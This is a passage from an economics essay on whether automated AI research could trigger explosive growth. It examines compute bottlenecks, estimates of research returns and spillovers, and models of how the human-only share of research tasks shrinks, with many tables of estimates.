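Research must get its equipment from the rest of the economy, so it matters whether hardware is becoming scarce there too. *Hardware and software* estimates that US software grew by 3.5 percent a year and hardware by 1.8 percent, dividing both workers and machines between the two categories. It first classifies the tasks in about 1,000 occupations as manual or cognitive. It then treats equipment used in manual jobs as mostly hardware and equipment used in cognitive jobs as mostly software. Buildings count entirely as hardware.

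| United States, 1968–2019 | Growth per year | Contribution to yearly output growth of 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labor | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| Machines and buildings | 2.8% | 0.6 points |
| Human cognitive work | 2.8% | 1.1 points |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 0.8 points |

Machines and human cognitive work grew at the same rate, as they do in Growiec's dual engine of research and equipment. But without the technical progress the paper assumes, cognitive work grew by only about 1.3 percent a year, much more slowly than machines.

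The classification also makes these figures a poor guide to research equipment. The method would count much of a microscope's value as software because the scientists who use it have cognitive jobs, even though the microscope performs a physical function. Growiec and his co-authors acknowledge that people do not always do cognitive work with "smart" devices.

### Computing power in AI research

In AI research, the main equipment is computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. A new training method may seem promising in theory but fail in a large model. If experiments and thinking are complements, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

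Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how much depends on this. They suppose that AI can do everything human AI researchers do, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers. Growth in the quality of algorithms is explosive if

- φ + λ > 1, when computing power and researchers are substitutes (σ above 1)
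- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, when σ is exactly 1 and γ is the weight of computing power in research
- φ > 1, when they are complements (σ below 1)

Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 1 for algorithm research, which corresponds to φ = 0 and λ = 1. With these values, the left side is 1 if the inputs are substitutes, which is exactly on the borderline. It is 0.5 if σ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, and 0 if they are complements. Davidson and colleagues leave out computing power for experiments, so their figure for the algorithm loop corresponds to the most favorable of these cases.

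To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database and pay from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. For the price of computing power, they used the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using. Data on research computing were scarcest, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

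As computing got cheaper relative to wages, labs used more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimate from the size of this response that σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the models they hope to improve, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured research equipment by the number of full-size experiments a lab could run, which is its research computing divided by its training computing. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

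The same behavior can produce both results. Suppose the price of computing power halves while wages stay the same, and labs respond by using six times as much of it per researcher. They seem to be replacing people with computing power, with an implied elasticity of about 2.6. Now suppose that over the same period the largest models have come to need ten times as much computing power to train. A full-size experiment then costs five times as much as before, and each researcher can run 40 percent fewer. The number of experiments has fallen much less than their price has risen, so labs seem unable to do without them, and the implied elasticity is only 0.3.

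| Data and method | σ, measuring equipment by computing power | σ, measuring it by full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But calculating prices differently brings the higher estimate below 1, and with a standard error of 0.10, the true value could be above or below 1.

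The lower estimate is no more secure. If research always uses a third as much computing power as training, the number of full-size experiments stays constant, and the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three.

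Perfect complements also fit poorly with the record of AI progress. If the number of experiments had stayed constant and extra researchers had added nothing, algorithms could have kept improving at a steady rate only with φ = 1. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year for more than a decade, so either φ is close to 1 or labs have found ways to do more with their experiments, perhaps by learning to predict from small models how large ones will behave. Whitfill and Wu include this skill in their model but hold it constant. If AI systems turn out to be much better at it than human researchers, a fixed stock of chips would limit them less.

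Past progress may also owe more to equipment than researchers usually estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers measured the returns to algorithm research while computing power was growing rapidly. Some algorithms are valuable only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. The returns to algorithm research would therefore be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

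Cunningham and colleagues write that AI progress requires computing power to run experiments, to run the AI systems that do the research, and to train the improved models. They add that a shortage of computing power for training could slow progress even if the research went well.

### When knowledge improves the machines

More equipment is only one way to relieve a shortage. Knowledge might also make each machine more productive. Growiec considers this case by multiplying hardware by A^κ:

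X = A^κ G₁(ζN, K)

For example, if κ = 0.5, a fourfold increase in knowledge doubles what each unit of hardware can do in both research and production.

If research uses equipment, any positive φ now makes growth explosive. The long-run growth rate of the machine stock, which was sb − d in the earlier model, becomes sbA^κ − d and rises without limit as knowledge accumulates. If machines multiply so fast that human thinking becomes scarce again, the growth rate of knowledge becomes proportional to A^φ, which also rises without limit.

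At φ = 0, hardware eventually becomes so productive that it no longer limits research, and knowledge then grows at a steady rate proportional to the human cognitive input. In the earlier numerical example, growth would rise from 1.67 percent a year to 10 percent, and doubling the human cognitive input would double that rate. If φ is negative, growth still fades.

Without research equipment, human hands are the scarce input, and κ measures how much knowledge improves what they can do. Research output approaches A^(φ+κ) × cζN, so the total exponent on knowledge is φ + κ (for κ up to 1). With φ = 0.5 and a constant population, growth slows toward zero if κ is 0.3, continues at a steady rate if κ is 0.5, and becomes explosive if κ is 0.7.

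### Physical limits and bounded gains

Growiec's thermodynamic objection to endlessly improving hardware rules out a permanently positive κ. *Hardware and software* also applies the objection to the past. Industrial machines became more productive partly by moving faster, and those gains are now largely exhausted. Computers have improved far more. The energy needed for a computation has halved every 18 months for 60 years, a trillionfold improvement. But physical constraints have already slowed the miniaturization of chips.

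A limit to improvements in equipment may not matter for decades. At one doubling every 18 months, the millionfold improvement in chips that Forethought considers physically possible would take another 30 years.

Bounded gains can also have permanent effects. Suppose that all machines in the numerical example become more productive once and then never improve again:

| One-time improvement in machines | Long-run growth with φ = 0 | Long-run growth of the machine stock with φ between 0 and 1 |
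|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 3% |
| Twofold | 4.2% | 11% |
| Tenfold | 8.3% | 75% |

Where machines determine the pace of growth, doubling their productivity nearly quadruples the growth rate. The same savings buy machines that produce twice as much, and the extra output pays for more machines, while the percentage lost to wear and tear stays the same. *Hardware and software* likewise predicts that a new and much more productive kind of hardware, such as quantum computers, could permanently speed up growth in a fully automated economy.

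The table assumes that every kind of machine improves, but better chips do not make a truck carry more or cells in a laboratory dish grow faster. If research needs both computing and physical experiments, the equipment that improves least will eventually limit it. AI research is unusual in that computers can run most of its experiments.

### How fast AI computing capacity is growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

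With growth like this, complementarity need not stop progress in AI algorithms. If AI researchers are plentiful and computing power is the scarce input, the long-run formula from Jones's model applies with computing power in place of people. At returns of 1, algorithms improve as fast as research computing grows. But if progress depends on full-size experiments, growth in computing power does not help when labs use it to train proportionally larger models.

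Spending cannot keep driving this growth for long. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and found that it was growing fourfold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring it to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of current US output. Growth in capacity would have to slow well before then unless chips improved much faster or economic growth sped up.

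Chips are improving in ways that raw computing power does not capture. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. So the number of AI researchers that the world's chips could run rose by about 77 percent relative to the computing power available for experiments. If researchers and experiments are complements, experiments are becoming the scarcer input.

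## How strong the spillovers are

With a φ of 0.3, growth would continue in Growiec's earlier model but fade in Jones's, because φ measures something different in each. We can learn little from data on past research until we put both models on the same scale.

### A common scale

The total knowledge exponent provides that scale, and it must reach 1 for growth to last with a constant population. The comparison below is inferred from the three models' equations and is not a published result.

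| Model | Total knowledge exponent | Smallest φ for lasting growth | Total if φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, people only | φ | 1 | 0.3 |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks human forever (θ = 0.5) | φ + λθ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Growiec, earlier model | 1 + φ | 0 | 1.3 |

(All rows take λ = 1.) Growiec's condition requires past ideas to help today's researchers at least in proportion to the stock of ideas. A positive φ in the basic model is not enough, because it means only that past ideas help to some degree. Economists can try to measure whether the help is strong enough to meet the condition.

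### Research effort and growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements. It treats growth as the number of researchers times research productivity, the percentage growth each researcher produces. In Romer's model, research productivity is constant. If growth holds steady only because the number of researchers keeps rising, research productivity must be falling, and its rate of decline gives β.

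Computer chips are a clear case of research becoming less productive. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern that engineers call Moore's Law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to an essay on the debate in the magazine Asterisk, density grew by a constant 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 7 percent a year. β is the ratio of these rates, 7/35, or 0.2.

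Research effort in the US economy as a whole has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of β as about 3.1, assuming λ is 1.

| | Growth per year | Rise in research effort | β | Total exponent | Time for growth to halve if effort stopped rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
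| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14 years |
| US crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 6- to 24-fold | 3 to 5.3 | −2 to −4.3 | 13 to 22 years |
| US productivity | 1.4% | 20-fold since the 1930s | 3.1 | −2.1 | 23 years |

(All rows take λ = 1. The β for crops is the growth rate of effort divided by that of yields.)

When chip density doubles, a researcher can add 74 percent more density than before, so past work does help. But steady growth would require 100 percent more, and the economy as a whole falls much further short of that.

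The last column shows that a high exponent alone does not make growth last. If research effort stayed constant, growth in chip density would halve sooner than productivity growth, because chip density doubles much faster and each doubling makes the next one harder.

The sign of the exponent also depends on the unit of measurement. If a chip becomes only 7 percent more useful when its density doubles, then usefulness grew by about 3.5 percent a year, β is 2, and the total exponent is −1 instead of 0.8, even though the engineers' work is the same. Such rescaling can turn a positive exponent into a negative one, but it cannot move the total from one side of 1 to the other. Whether the total reaches 1 is therefore more meaningful than whether φ is positive.

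### What counts as research effort

Bloom and colleagues had no direct count of the researchers behind US productivity growth, so they divided national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of such men that the spending could have hired.

That budget also pays for equipment, so the estimate of −2.1 already includes any productivity researchers gained from having more and better machines. Adding a separate bonus for equipment would count that gain twice. Growiec and his co-authors suspect that a shortage of equipment explains part of the measured decline, but the size of that part cannot be estimated from the spending data.

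The choice of companies also affects the result. The blog Nintil rechecked the Moore's Law case and objected that the sample mixes manufacturers with firms such as Broadcom, which may never have produced a record-setting chip. Intel dominates the spending totals. Its research budget rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose 2.4-fold.

Nintil then looked only at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment, which work to fit more transistors into less space. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about eightfold after dividing by wages. Adjusting for consumer prices instead makes little difference. An eightfold rise in 20 years gives a β of about 0.3 and a total exponent of 0.7, close to the original result. Nintil initially criticized the sample but concludes that no plausible choice of firms would make research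 productivity constant. It also cites a study that used the same method on firms in Germany and China and found the same decline.

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable consensus that constant research effort does not produce constant progress, at least when progress means percentage growth. Researchers disagree mostly about why this happens.

### Duplication or harder ideas

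Research productivity could fall because ideas get harder to find, which lowers φ, or because researchers repeat more of each other's work as their numbers grow, which means a low λ. Bloom and colleagues assumed no duplication when they calculated their figure of 3.1. Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents from the same US data but could not.

The two exponents are hard to estimate separately because effort and productivity have both risen so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. When two series move together this closely, it is impossible to determine statistically which of them accounts for the change in research productivity. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 yearly observations hold about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Their best estimates are 5.4 for β (standard error 2.5) and 1.3 for λ (standard error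 0.8).

The ratio of the two, r, is easier to estimate. They estimate it at about 0.25, close to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32. But the same r is compatible with very different spillovers. With r = 0.32, φ is −2.1 if λ is 1, about −0.6 if λ is 0.5, and +0.2 if λ is 0.25. We therefore can't tell from these data whether existing knowledge helps or hinders the average US researcher.

This matters less for the future of growth than it might seem. As long as extra researchers add anything, an r of 0.32 implies that β is positive and that the total exponent is below 1. Jones and Tonetti's condition, φ + λθ ≥ 1, is the same as θ ≥ 1/r, so it depends on the two exponents only through r. To meet it at r = 0.32, people would have to improve at their own tasks about three times as fast as knowledge grows. Jones and Tonetti estimate that they improve half as fast as knowledge grows.

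More fundamentally, the data provide only weak evidence that research effort affects productivity. Erdil and colleagues tested the hypothesis that it has no effect and could not reject it (p = 0.13). Hardly anyone believes that research is useless, so spending divided by wages is probably a poor measure of the research that raises productivity. If so, the estimate of β is also less reliable than its wide acceptance suggests.

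### The evidence from patents

Many other studies measure new knowledge by patents, and their results look quite different. In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, a meta-analysis of the published estimates, Neves and Sequeira (2018) found that the average spillover is "less than but close to one" and highly significant.

If φ were 0.9 for the economy, growth would still fade with a constant population, but so slowly that it might not matter. A growth rate of 2 percent would take 500 years to halve.

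Duplication cannot explain the gap between this value and −2.1. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2018), a companion analysis of λ, found duplication that Erdil and colleagues describe as fairly strong. But reconciling a φ of 0.9 with an r of 0.32 would require a λ of about 0.03, which means that doubling the number of researchers would raise their output by only 2 percent.

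A better explanation is that the studies measure different kinds of knowledge. Neves and Sequeira found lower spillovers in studies that did not measure existing knowledge by the stock of patents. Past patents may help inventors produce new patents much more than they help raise productivity. Estimates were also higher in studies that included foreign research and lower in those that used regional data or only rich countries. This makes sense if researchers learn from the whole world, and it suggests that narrow studies miss part of the spillover.

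"Spillover" can also mean the effect of one firm's research on other firms' productivity. *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, a meta-analysis of studies of this effect, finds a positive average that is smaller than most reviews report. The effect is too small to matter in practice when the analysis includes only studies with enough statistical power, although it is large among firms, industries and countries in the OECD. These results measure how widely the benefits of research spread, not whether research makes later discoveries easier, so they provide little evidence about φ.

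### Are ideas getting harder to find, or harder to sell?

The most direct challenge to Bloom and colleagues also uses patents. Asterisk describes a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and four co-authors, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which links census data on US firms to their patents. The average firm's patents per dollar of research spending have risen by 50 percent since 1977. The data vary too much to be sure of the increase, but they show no sign of the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues' results would predict.

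Today's patents may be more trivial than older ones, so Fort and her co-authors also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The telephone and the typewriter were breakthroughs by this test. Firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as they did in 1977.

An Asterisk essay concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. It cites research showing that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, while less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It also reports that the stock market now values the average patent less. The essay takes this as a sign that good technology earns smaller rewards, but we would expect the same decline if the average patent had become less useful.

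Even if Fort and her co-authors are right, their results do not imply that growth can last with a constant research effort. That would require patents per dollar to rise as fast as the stock of patents, which means a φ of 1. If patents per dollar are constant, φ is 0. If the stock grew by 2.4 percent a year, as it did in Growiec, McAdam and Mućk's data, it rose about 2.6-fold in 40 years. A 50 percent rise in patents per dollar over that period then gives a φ of roughly 0.4, well above −2.1 and well below 1.

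The breakthrough figures suggest stronger spillovers, since breakthroughs per dollar tripled while the patent stock grew 2.6-fold. But if patents per dollar rose only by half over the same period, breakthroughs became a larger share of all patents, and their own stock must have grown more than 2.6-fold. The exponent for breakthroughs could therefore be above or below 1.

Worse markets could also have distorted Bloom and colleagues' estimate. If worse markets took half a percentage point off productivity growth each year, ideas would have contributed 1.9 percent a year instead of 1.4, making β about 2.3 and the total exponent −1.3. The total exponent would be zero only if ideas had contributed 4.4 percent a year, three times the recorded growth of productivity.

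The explanation also works better in some fields than in others. Crop yields can stagnate because farmers do not buy the best new seeds, as Asterisk points out. Weak competition between firms seems less able to explain the chip data, because they record the density that engineers achieved, not how well the chips sold.

### Returns to research on AI algorithms

Studies of AI algorithms usually estimate r and test whether it is above 1. That threshold has no special importance when people do the research. Chip research has an r of about 5, but denser chips did not create more chip researchers, so companies had to keep hiring them.

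If AI researchers can substitute for computing power, Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1. This is equivalent to λ > β, or r > 1.

With r = 2, doubling cumulative research makes algorithms four times as efficient, so four times as many AI researchers can work on the next doubling. With r = 0.5, it makes them only 1.4 times as efficient. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, so it takes longer, and progress slows. This test is also easier to apply than Jones's condition, because it requires only the ratio of λ to β.

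The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. They converted strength into efficiency, meaning how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one. The conversion matters because, as Ord notes, standard chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress looks linear in ratings and exponential in the odds of winning.

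The estimated r for chess programming is 0.83, with a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39. φ is therefore about 0.5, so existing knowledge helps chess programmers, though less than proportionally. The standard error of r is 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

The chess data also show that a common shortcut for estimating r can be unreliable. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent. The shortcut divides the first rate by the second, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the result of the full analysis. It works well when both series have grown exponentially for a long time, but Stockfish's development was much more uneven.

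For other kinds of software, researchers often have only one average rate of progress and a rough count of papers or authors. Erdil and colleagues combined such data with deliberately vague starting assumptions that allowed r to range from 0.03 to 38. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the same approach for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compared progress in the efficiency of running AI models with growth in AI companies' staff.

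| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of new versions |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Authors of papers |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers |
| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Authors of papers |
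| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Papers |
| Efficiency of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff of AI companies |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Authors of papers |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Authors of papers |

(The ranges are 90 percent intervals, except for chess and Tadepalli's estimate, where they are 95 percent intervals.)

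Most central estimates of r for AI are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that algorithms have probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Tadepalli lists the paper's range for r as 1 to 4.

In Eth and Davidson's evidence, the rate of progress depends heavily on the task chosen. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 to 6 months in translation, and every 25 days in the video game Dota. Among algorithms in general, nearly half of the families they cite barely improved over several decades. They give most weight to language models and settle on a doubling time of about six months. If staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses, simple division would give an r of 1.6.

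Tadepalli's own estimate pools four measures of progress, which disagree by a factor of more than ten:

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | r by simple division |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
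| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

The last row comes from a study that retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. Only the remaining factor of 2.6 was independent of scale, which suggests how far r could fall if the supply of chips stopped growing.

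Ho and Whitfill are similarly cautious about their own figures. As an alternative to counting papers, they looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research input, r comes out at about 0.96.

That figure still depends on computing growing along with the number of researchers. If the number of AI researchers rises while chips stay fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 1, r falls to a third of its value. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates fall below 1 too. If the elasticity is lower than 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for complements applies, and no value of r is large enough.

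Some errors probably work in the other direction. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, but a count of language papers or company staff misses such contributions. Ho and Whitfill think that research outside the leading companies has grown more slowly than research inside them. If so, including it would reduce the measured growth of effort and raise r.

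They doubt that more analysis of historical data will resolve this and suggest experiments instead. One would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. The second is expensive because testing at the largest scale takes as much computing as training a leading model.

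### Whether the exponents stay constant

All these estimates describe the past, while the growth models assume that φ and λ stay constant forever. Economists chose this form largely because it is simple and flexible. Nintil compares the particle accelerators at CERN with Marie Curie's laboratory. The accelerators are far more complex, but today's physicists also have far better tools. The models don't settle whether the difficulty of research grows faster than the power of the tools, and no obvious law makes it do so, let alone by the same margin in every period.

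Ord gives an example of how a changing exponent could mislead us. Suppose the contribution of each AI researcher rises with the logarithm of the total number, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. The combined exponent on A is then 1.43 when A is 10, 1.14 when it is 1,000 and 1.07 when it is a million. Someone who measured 1.14 and assumed it was constant would predict infinite capabilities by a certain date. But growth would keep accelerating without capabilities ever becoming infinite in finite time.

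The exponent could also fall below 1 after a period of acceleration, or rise above it after a period of slowing growth. Ord therefore argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. The measurements are still evidence, and knowing whether the exponent has been rising or falling would help. But most of the AI estimates use a single average rate of progress, which cannot show a trend.

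The duplication exponent, λ, is at least as doubtful. Economists developed the research equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Automated AI research could multiply that number by a thousand in a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If λ is a constant above zero, the equation predicts that they could. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing quality of algorithms limits the progress that more researchers can add at any one time, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

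Growiec's result is especially sensitive to changes of this kind because it concerns the very long run. In his equation, a φ slightly above zero takes centuries to have a visible effect, and growth eventually fades if φ turns negative in the meantime. The historical record is short by comparison. Chip density doubled about 20 times between 1971 and 2014, but US productivity rose only about 2.5-fold between 1948 and 2014. The estimate of −2.1 for the whole economy is therefore based on little more than one doubling of the stock of knowledge.

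## Whether the human share of tasks stays fixed or keeps shrinking

If φ for the whole economy is close to −2, spillovers alone cannot sustain growth with a constant population. Automation might sustain it by letting the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Two partly automated economies might both need people for 3 percent of their tasks today. In the first, that share stays fixed forever. In the second, it falls to 1.5 percent in ten years and 0.75 percent ten years after that. As in Jones and Tonetti's long-run cases, growth can fade in the first economy and explode in the second.

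### The ceiling that human tasks put on research

Tadepalli models AI research that never becomes fully automated. The model has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips to run AI researchers on. Research consists of many complementary tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a fraction that grows as the technology improves.

Let L be the number of human researchers and u the human-only share. However plentiful AI labor becomes, total research effort cannot exceed

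ceiling = L / u^(1/(1−σ))

Halving the human-only share of tasks raises this ceiling in two ways. Each remaining human-only task gets twice as many people, which doubles the ceiling. There are also half as many of these tasks to limit output, which multiplies the ceiling by a further 2.96 if σ is 0.61, or by 1.35 if σ is 0.3. Together, the two effects raise the ceiling 5.9-fold at the higher σ and 2.7-fold at the lower.

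If AI labor is finite, research effort also cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI labor. The table starts with 100 human researchers, uses the model's formula with σ = 0.61, and gives AI labor and research effort in units of one human researcher.

| Human-only share | AI labor of 1,000 | AI labor of 10,000 | Unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 430 | 550 | 590 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 6,800 | 37,000 |
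| 1% | 1,100 | 10,100 | 13 million |

If people must do half the tasks, ten times as much AI labor raises research effort by only about a quarter. But if AI labor stays at 1,000, cutting the human-only share from 10 percent to 1 percent does not raise research effort, because the same AI labor is spread over more tasks.

### Two conditions for accelerating progress

With A now standing for the level of AI technology, and R for research effort, the research equation gives its growth rate as

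g = δ R^λ / A^β

where β is 1 − φ, as before. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in the technology lets the same chips supply ε percent more AI labor and shrinks the human-only share by μ percent. AI labor then rises in proportion to A^ε, and the human ceiling in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)).

Progress speeds up only if R^λ grows faster than A^β. Since research effort cannot outgrow either AI labor or the human ceiling for long, both of these conditions must hold:

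- **Efficiency:** λε > β
- **Human-only share:** λμ/(1−σ) > β

Dividing the left side of each condition by β gives a return to research, which must exceed 1 for the condition to hold. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labor doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The return on the human-only share is the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of research. In the long run, progress depends on the smaller return. It accelerates if that return is above 1, settles at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1.

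When both conditions hold, technology in the model becomes infinite by some finite date, and the share of tasks that only humans can do reaches zero at the same moment. Some tasks therefore still require people at every finite level of technology, but this does not prevent an explosion.

The efficiency condition depends on the stock of chips being fixed. Tadepalli assumes this because an explosion driven by algorithms could be over before anyone built many more chips. Over decades, an economy can add AI labor by building chips, even if algorithms improve slowly, but the condition on the human-only share would still apply.

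### If the share stops shrinking

Setting μ to zero fixes the ceiling, so progress fades for every φ below 1, as it does in Aghion and colleagues' model.

However, the fading can start late. If people had to do 3 percent of research tasks forever, research effort could still rise up to 150-fold with σ = 0.3 and up to 8,000-fold with σ = 0.61. With φ = 0 and λ = 1, progress could stay above its original rate until algorithms had improved by the same factor as research effort.

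In Growiec's earlier model, people also keep essential tasks permanently, but growth can last because knowledge multiplies the output of human thinking. Tadepalli's human researchers never get better at the tasks that only they can do. The two mechanisms can be combined. If a 1 percent gain in knowledge makes people θ percent more productive at their own tasks and shrinks the human-only share by μ percent, then growth with a constant population requires

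**φ + λ(θ + μ/(1−σ)) ≥ 1**

This combined condition is inferred from the models' equations and assumes that machine work keeps up. When μ = 0, it becomes Jones and Tonetti's condition for tasks that stay human forever. If θ and λ also equal 1, it becomes Growiec's requirement that φ be at least zero.

The next table shows the percentage by which the human-only share must shrink for each 1 percent gain in knowledge, with λ = 1 and σ = 0.3.

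| φ | People never improve (θ = 0) | People improve half as fast as knowledge (θ = 0.5) | People improve as fast as knowledge (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| −2 | 2.1 | 1.75 | 1.4 |

A positive spillover reduces the automation needed for growth, but growth is still possible with a strongly negative one. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for US private business, the human share shrinks by 1.7 percent a year while knowledge grows by about 1 percent. With a strongly negative spillover (φ = −2) and θ = 0.5, growth at that rate requires the human share to shrink by about 1.75 percent a year, so the historical pace of automation was almost exactly enough.

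### How fast the human-only share of AI research is shrinking

No one has published a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the pace of automation from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this length as a "time horizon". An AI system with a four-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

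The calculation treats every task shorter than the horizon as automated and every longer one as human-only. It also assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a power law, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same percentage of the remaining work. That percentage is about 60 percent in the best fit to METR's tasks.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5- to 7.5-fold |
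| Growth in research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9- to 3.2-fold |
| Growth in the time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8- to 10.6-fold |
| Part of horizon growth due to better algorithms | 46% | 31–71% |
| Remaining human work automated per doubling of the horizon | 60% | 30–73% |
| Elasticity between research tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

At the baseline values, better algorithms alone shrink the human-only share by about 69 percent a year. The condition requires a decline of only 28 percent a year, because research staff grew 2.4-fold and complementary tasks magnify the effect of automation on the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated pace is about three and a half times the required one, which gives a return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

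In this calibration, the human-only share probably shrinks fast enough, and efficiency is the more likely obstacle. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

The estimate of 3.45 for the return on the human-only share is uncertain. The 60 percent figure comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one hour or more raises the count to 27 and lowers the figure to about 30 percent per doubling. With that lower figure and Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the return falls to 0.77 and growth eventually fades. No direct estimate of σ for AI research exists, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, from Epoch AI's model of the wider economy.

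The power law also assumes that no fixed share of the work stays human forever, because it implies that a long enough horizon covers any given fraction of the work. If 3 percent of research required something that a longer horizon did not provide, such as legal responsibility for a decision, the human share would stop shrinking at 3 percent. The available data could not show this in advance.

### Why 49 percent is not a probability

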